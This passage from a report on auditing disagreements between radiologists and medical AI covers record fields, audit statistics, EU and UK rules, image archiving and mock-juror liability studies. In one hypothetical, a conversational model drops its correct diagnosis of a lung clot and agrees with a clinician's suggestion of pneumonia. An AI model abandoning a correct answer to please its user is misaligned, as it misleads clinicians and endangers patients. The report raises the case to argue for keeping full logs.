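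| Later outcome | Interval cancer, October 2025, inside the area the AI had marked |

Software can fill in most of these fields. The clinicians add their opinions and a reason, and someone links the outcome once it is known.

A reviewer can tell from this record that the AI was right about both the woman and the place, that Reader A reached an independent view, and that the panel relied on an earlier mammogram. The reviewer can reopen both sets of images and check whether the density had stayed the same. If the record contained only "AI positive, not recalled", this case would look the same as those in the AIMS study where the AI had marked only the wrong place.

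The clinician's first opinion is the easiest field to lose, because a suspicion that a radiologist drops after seeing the AI's output never appears in the final report.

The record should include the version of the imaging software as well as the version of the AI. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), from the Royal College of Radiologists, describes a site where a routine upgrade to the mammography system tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all examinations. The AI had not changed, and the rate returned to normal once the site had a new threshold for the upgraded images. A reviewer who did not know about the upgrade might blame the radiologists for suddenly rejecting so many of the AI's flags.

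For a conversational model, the record should contain the whole exchange, the model's version, its standing instructions and the patient data it received. The most important part is the answer the model gave before anyone objected. Suppose a model first attributes a patient's breathlessness to a blood clot in the lung. The clinician replies that pneumonia is more likely, the model agrees, and the clinician writes in the notes that the AI supported a diagnosis of pneumonia. If a scan later shows a clot, someone reading only the notes would conclude that both were wrong. The full exchange would show that the model's first answer was right, that it changed the answer after the clinician disagreed, and whether the clinician had offered new evidence or only an opinion.

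Asking the model again later can't replace a record made at the time, because the model can answer the same case differently each time and the developer may have replaced it. Stored exchanges contain private medical details. The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* advises practices to log the data that AI tools access and to make sure someone can audit those logs.

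### Counting who was right but overruled

Suppose a screening service records 1,000 disagreements between an AI and a first reader, then waits three years for the outcomes. In each case, either the AI or the reader was right, so each case fits into one of eight cells. The counts are invented.

| Who was right | Service followed them | Service overruled them | Share overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, warning of cancer | 8 | 12 | 60% |
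| AI, giving an all-clear | 189 | 106 | 36% |
| Reader, warning of cancer | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| Reader, giving an all-clear | 628 | 52 | 8% |

In total, the service overruled the AI in 118 of the 315 cases where the AI was right (37%), and the reader in 53 of the 685 cases where the reader was right (8%). Of the 118, 106 were women without cancer whom the service recalled because the reader had flagged them, and only 12 were cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbiters dismissed. Without this breakdown, the totals make the arbiters look prejudiced against the AI. The two kinds of error also need different remedies, so an audit should report all four rows.

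The rate in the row that matters most for missed cancers is the least certain. With 12 dismissals out of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%. A service would need to pool records from several years or several sites before using this rate to judge an individual arbiter.

The other fields help explain the counts. If the recorded reason for nine of the 12 dismissals was "unchanged since the last mammogram", the service could review how its arbiters use earlier images. If most of the dismissed cases had AI scores just above the operating point, arbiters might need to see the scores. If the AI had marked the wrong place in most of them, the software would need review.

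### Why agreement rates mislead

Agreement between the AI and the final report is much easier to measure than accuracy, because it doesn't require waiting for outcomes. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to track it. In one example from its guidance, a rise in the disagreement rate from 3% to 8% between two audits could prompt a review of the affected cases.

A change like that is a useful warning, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the clinicians have got worse. At a European radiology congress in March 2026, the radiologist Hugh Harvey suggested comparing colleagues (Carey 2026, *ECR*). If everyone in a department keeps disagreeing with the AI, the problem is probably the AI, but if only one radiologist does, the problem may be that radiologist. That radiologist could also be the only person still checking the AI's output, so the department would need to know how the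 disputed cases turned out.

High agreement can be a bad sign. In an invented audit of 1,000 chest X-rays, 60 patients have a pneumothorax, which is air around the lung that can make it collapse. The AI and the radiologist both find 40 of these, the AI alone finds six, the radiologist alone finds eight, and both miss six. The AI also raises 20 false alarms, which the radiologist rejects. If the radiologist starts trusting the AI's all-clears and drops the eight findings that the AI missed, the two will agree more often, but both will miss those eight cases.

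| | Radiologist reads independently | Radiologist copies the AI's all-clears |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Pneumothoraces the audit knows about | 54 | 46 |
| AI's apparent sensitivity | 85% | 100% |
| AI's true sensitivity | 77% | 77% |
| Pneumothoraces both miss | 6 | 14 |

Agreement improves and the AI's sensitivity appears perfect, but more than twice as many patients go home with a missed pneumothorax. The audit is misleading because experts review only the disagreements, and any case that both the clinician and the AI cleared counts as correct.

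In the Royal College of Radiologists' sample audit for pneumothorax, experts review discrepancies, but a case counts as a true negative whenever the AI result and the report are both negative. The audit therefore misses any pneumothorax that both missed. Using pathology results or patients' final outcomes as the reference standard, which the same guidance elsewhere describes as ideal, would solve this problem.

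Reviewing a random sample of cleared cases is an inefficient way to find missed diagnoses. In the first version of the invented audit, the AI and the clinicians both cleared the same 926 X-rays, six of them wrongly, so a sample of 100 would probably contain one missed pneumothorax or none. It would be more efficient to check which patients had an abnormal scan soon afterwards, or to oversample cases that the AI scored just below its operating point. Breast screening services can check interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one is due.

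The sample audit does include one valuable safeguard. Before the AI goes live, it runs in "shadow mode", with its results hidden from clinicians, so the department has a set of independent human readings. Under the guidance, the department uses them to calculate an enhanced detection rate, the share of confirmed cases that the AI found and the original report missed. In the invented audit, this would be six of 54, or 11%.

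### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act treats AI medical devices as high-risk, and the industry body MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) confirms that they kept that status in this year's amendment. Four of the Act's articles affect the record:

- Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace how the system worked and identify risks (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the text).
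- Article 14 requires designs that let human overseers understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*.
- Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers, such as manufacturers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, such as hospitals. The European Commission's *Article 26* also lists their duties to assign competent overseers, monitor the system and report serious incidents.

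None of these articles requires a record of whether the clinician agreed with the AI. Article 12 does require logs to identify the people who verify a result, but only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition. A hospital could therefore comply with the Act and still have no record of who dismissed a flag on a mammogram, or why.

Six months is also far too short for screening, where a missed cancer can take three years to come to light. Both retention rules require a period that suits the system's purpose, which for breast screening arguably means several years. But a hospital that kept the AI's output for only the six-month minimum could delete it before anyone knew whether it was right.

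The four articles will apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. (The earlier date of 2 December 2027 is for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act; medical devices come under Annex I.) FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) gives August 2030 as the separate deadline for older systems intended for public authorities, which may include some hospitals.

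The duties could shrink before then. The amending act, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the Commission to limit requirements where product law already gives equivalent protection. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) adds that a pending revision of the medical device rules would make those rules the primary framework.

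Since October 2024, UK radiation-safety regulations have required providers to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret images made with ionising radiation. The inventory must list the company, product, current version, and the years in which the hospital installed the product and its current version. Because it has to give only the year of installation, the inventory may not show which version analysed a particular scan.

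Guidance from the Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to asking for a record of disagreement, because it calls for departments to track disagreement rates, which they can't do without one. But the guidance is not law, and a department can calculate a rate without recording the clinician's opinion before and after seeing the AI's output, or the reason for the disagreement. For incidents, the guidance directs NHS hospitals to their own reporting systems, the medicines regulator's Yellow Card scheme and an NHS standard for managing clinical risk. An incident is an event that caused or nearly caused injury, or affected someone's diagnosis or treatment. If a clinician dismisses an AI flag and a cancer later appears, that might count as an incident, but most disagreements never would.

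In January 2026 the Royal College of Radiologists called for a single national monitoring system that would let clinicians report AI errors easily. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, a European Society of Radiology consensus, says that current EU laws lack guidance specific to imaging.

According to the American College of Radiology, the US FDA requires manufacturers to supply instructions describing how to use an AI and how it performed in testing. The agency's rules on reporting harm cover deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but not an ordinary rejected flag. In the FDA's description of the prostate software Galen Second Read, a pathologist who rejects an alert does not have to do anything further.

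The American College of Radiology's document is voluntary. It says practices should consider whether radiologists report the AI's output and whether they agreed with it, and notes that some states may require them to report the output. It also says practices "may" monitor how often users override the AI.

### Should AI marks stay in the image archive?

Hospitals store scans in a picture archiving and communication system (PACS), where other doctors can open them years later. Radiologists disagree about whether the AI's marks should be saved there. Three American breast radiologists described their practices to Hall (2026) on *The Reading Room Podcast*.

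Manisha Bahl's department does not save the output of its breast ultrasound AI. The software analyzes only the current images, so it may recommend a biopsy for a mass that Bahl knows has been stable for a year. Saving every result would have meant explaining each disagreement in the report, which the department thought unnecessary and potentially confusing for patients.

Amy Patel's facility saves the marks for monitoring and audits. Wendie Berg also favours documentation and points out that algorithms change quickly. A newer version may give a different result for the same scan, so a hospital that has not saved the original output cannot prove what it was.

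The file format can solve much of the clutter problem. In its consultation draft *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, the Royal College of Radiologists prefers structured files that hold the AI's findings and outlines separately from the scan, so that viewers can turn the marks on and off. The College still accepts "secondary captures", copies of the image with the marks burned in, but warns that trainees cannot "unsee" them.

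The American College of Radiology takes a middle position, advising against permanently storing AI output unless a physician has incorporated it into the normal reporting process. That would keep unexamined output away from other doctors and patients. But if practices also applied this advice to their audit data, they could lose the AI results that clinicians had ignored, which an auditor would particularly want to see.

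A stronger argument for deleting the AI's output is that keeping it may affect the clinician's decision. Mark Watts, an imaging executive who chose not to keep such marks at a 19-hospital system, cites a chest X-ray experiment by Bernstein and colleagues that used sham AI results. Radiologists were less likely to follow a wrong result when they believed that rejected results would be deleted than when they believed these would stay on file. Watts suggests that keeping the result makes overruling the AI feel like a recorded conflict that a lawyer could later exploit.

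The experiment had only six readers, and it tested only whether people resist wrong advice. An AI result that isn't saved might also be easier to ignore when it is right. A hospital could keep the output in an audit database, separate from the patient's images, but radiologists would still know it existed, and local law would determine whether a court could obtain it.

### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

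Clinicians worried about the legal risk of saving software's marks before modern AI. AuntMinnie's *Tackling medicolegal concerns in PACS* describes a survey from the era of computer-aided detection (CAD) in which 23% of clinicians generally archived the software's output and 72% rarely or never did. Among mammographers, 81% worried that archived results might lead to more lawsuits or greater liability. The radiologist Leonard Berlin warned in AuntMinnie's *CAD marks to save or not to save* that if a cancer developed where the software had left a mark, a jury would assume the radiologist had made an error of judgement.

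Bernstein, Baird and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 mock jurors read about a radiologist sued for missing a brain bleed, and 682 read about a missed cancer. The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of five versions of the case. The table shows the share of jurors who sided with the patient.

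| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it; 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it; 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct AI flag hurt the radiologist's defence. Bernstein says in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. Telling jurors how often the AI was wrong removed this disadvantage entirely in the brain-bleed case but only partly in the cancer case.

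In breast screening, about 99% of the flags raised only by the AI are false alarms. Giving a radiologist that figure might help more than the 50% used here, but this is an untested guess. The possibility is still a reason for hospitals to record local error rates for disputed flags as well as the manufacturer's figures.

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors. In the case they read, the AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist rejected the flag, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage after receiving a clot-dissolving drug. Of the 142 jurors told that the radiologist had looked at the scan once, with the AI's result already available, 106 (74.7%) sided with the patient. Of the 140 told that the radiologist had interpreted the scan first without the AI and then again with it,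 74 (52.9%) did.

The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions, so jurors apparently judged how careful the process was. A time-stamped first opinion, which auditors need anyway, would let a radiologist prove that the first reading took place.

Jurors in real trials hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, while these participants read a short description and answered individually. Attitudes may also shift as people get used to AI. In Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Bernstein says that perceptions of AI, and of human liability when people use it, are changing quickly.

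### Does liability make clinicians defer, or leave no record?

The jury results give radiologists a reason to accept flags they would otherwise reject. Rejecting a correct flag made jurors more hostile to the radiologist, while missing something the AI also missed made no significant difference unless jurors knew the AI's error rate. The experiments did not include a case in which a patient had needless tests because a radiologist accepted a false alarm. If lawsuits over such tests are rarer than those over missed cancers, radiologists are legally safest recalling more people.

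Little evidence shows how much this legal pressure changes decisions. The American survey on brain bleeds covered radiologists' legal worries but not their decisions. In Aberdeen, senior readers still dismissed 96% of the flags that only the AI had raised, although they worked in groups and under a different legal system.

The pressure not to record disagreements is easier to see. Attendees at the congress session that Carey describes worried that someone could use a recorded disagreement against them, and perhaps very few radiologists report AI errors to the manufacturer. Harvey estimated that radiologists who use AI see discrepancies in up to 5% to 10% of their reports, yet published safety data include few reported problems. Reluctance is probably only part of the reason, because some products give busy radiologists no easy way to report an error.

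Deleting AI output may protect radiologists less than they expect. In AIMS, the AI flagged only about 28% of the interval and next-round cancers. For most cancers that emerged later, a saved record would therefore show that the AI had seen nothing either. Combining those proportions with the jury results gives a rough idea of the balance:

| Average share siding with the patient | Brain-bleed results | Cancer results |
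|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |
| AI output kept, no error rates given | 56% | 68% |
| AI output kept, error rates given | 38% | 61% |

On these figures, keeping the AI's output makes little difference on average, and helps the radiologist if the jury also learns the error rates. The calculation combines an AI's results in breast screening with jurors' reactions to other cases. It also assumes that patients are equally likely to sue whether or not the AI flagged the scan, though a saved flag might encourage a lawsuit. Jurors may also distrust a hospital that deleted the AI's result, an effect these experiments did not measure.

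The Royal College of Radiologists' draft says that radiologists remain legally responsible for interpreting images whether or not they used AI. In its January position, the college asked for a national deliberation on liability that would include manufacturers, regulators and clinicians. Until the law is clearer, hospitals will ask clinicians to document disagreements but won't be able to tell them how a court would use the record.

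### Telling patients about a disagreement

Patients react badly when a radiologist recommends less testing than the AI. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies* (2025), Madanay and colleagues asked 1,606 American adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. Each participant read one of four randomly assigned versions of a report and a transcript of a follow-up conversation. Participants rated their agreement with the radiologist from 1 to 6 and chose between a repeat scan in six months and immediate further imaging.

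| Version | Radiologist's advice | Average agreement | Chose what the radiologist advised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Wait six months | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI agrees | Wait six months | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| AI sees lower risk | More imaging now | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| AI sees higher risk | Wait six months | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Participants in the last group were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends. Overall, participants did not penalise a radiologist in this way for recommending more testing than the AI, though those who generally prefer to avoid medical treatment disagreed with that advice more strongly than others did. These same participants did not significantly favour the radiologist who recommended less testing than the AI.

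If patients see the AI's output, a dismissed flag may therefore still lead to further tests. If the 1,290 women whose flags the Aberdeen readers dismissed had learned of them and reacted as these participants did, about 195 more of them would have wanted immediate tests. For comparison, routine reading recalled roughly 490 women. However, people could react quite differently to a real mammogram than to an imagined lung scan.

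The AI Act would not normally require hospitals to tell patients that the AI and the clinician disagreed. Article 26 obliges deployers to inform people about AI-assisted decisions only for the uses listed in Annex III, and even then they need only disclose that AI was used. The American College of Radiology leaves it to practices to consider whether patients should have direct access to the AI's output.

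The way clinicians explain a disagreement may matter a great deal. The written results in the experiment gave two measurements of the same nodule, 7 mm and 9 mm, with no reason to prefer the radiologist's and no error rate for the AI. Bahl, by contrast, could tell a patient that a mass had not changed for a year and that the AI had not seen the earlier scans. Madanay and colleagues call for research on how to communicate such disagreements, and the jury experiments suggest that including the AI's error rate would be a good first test.
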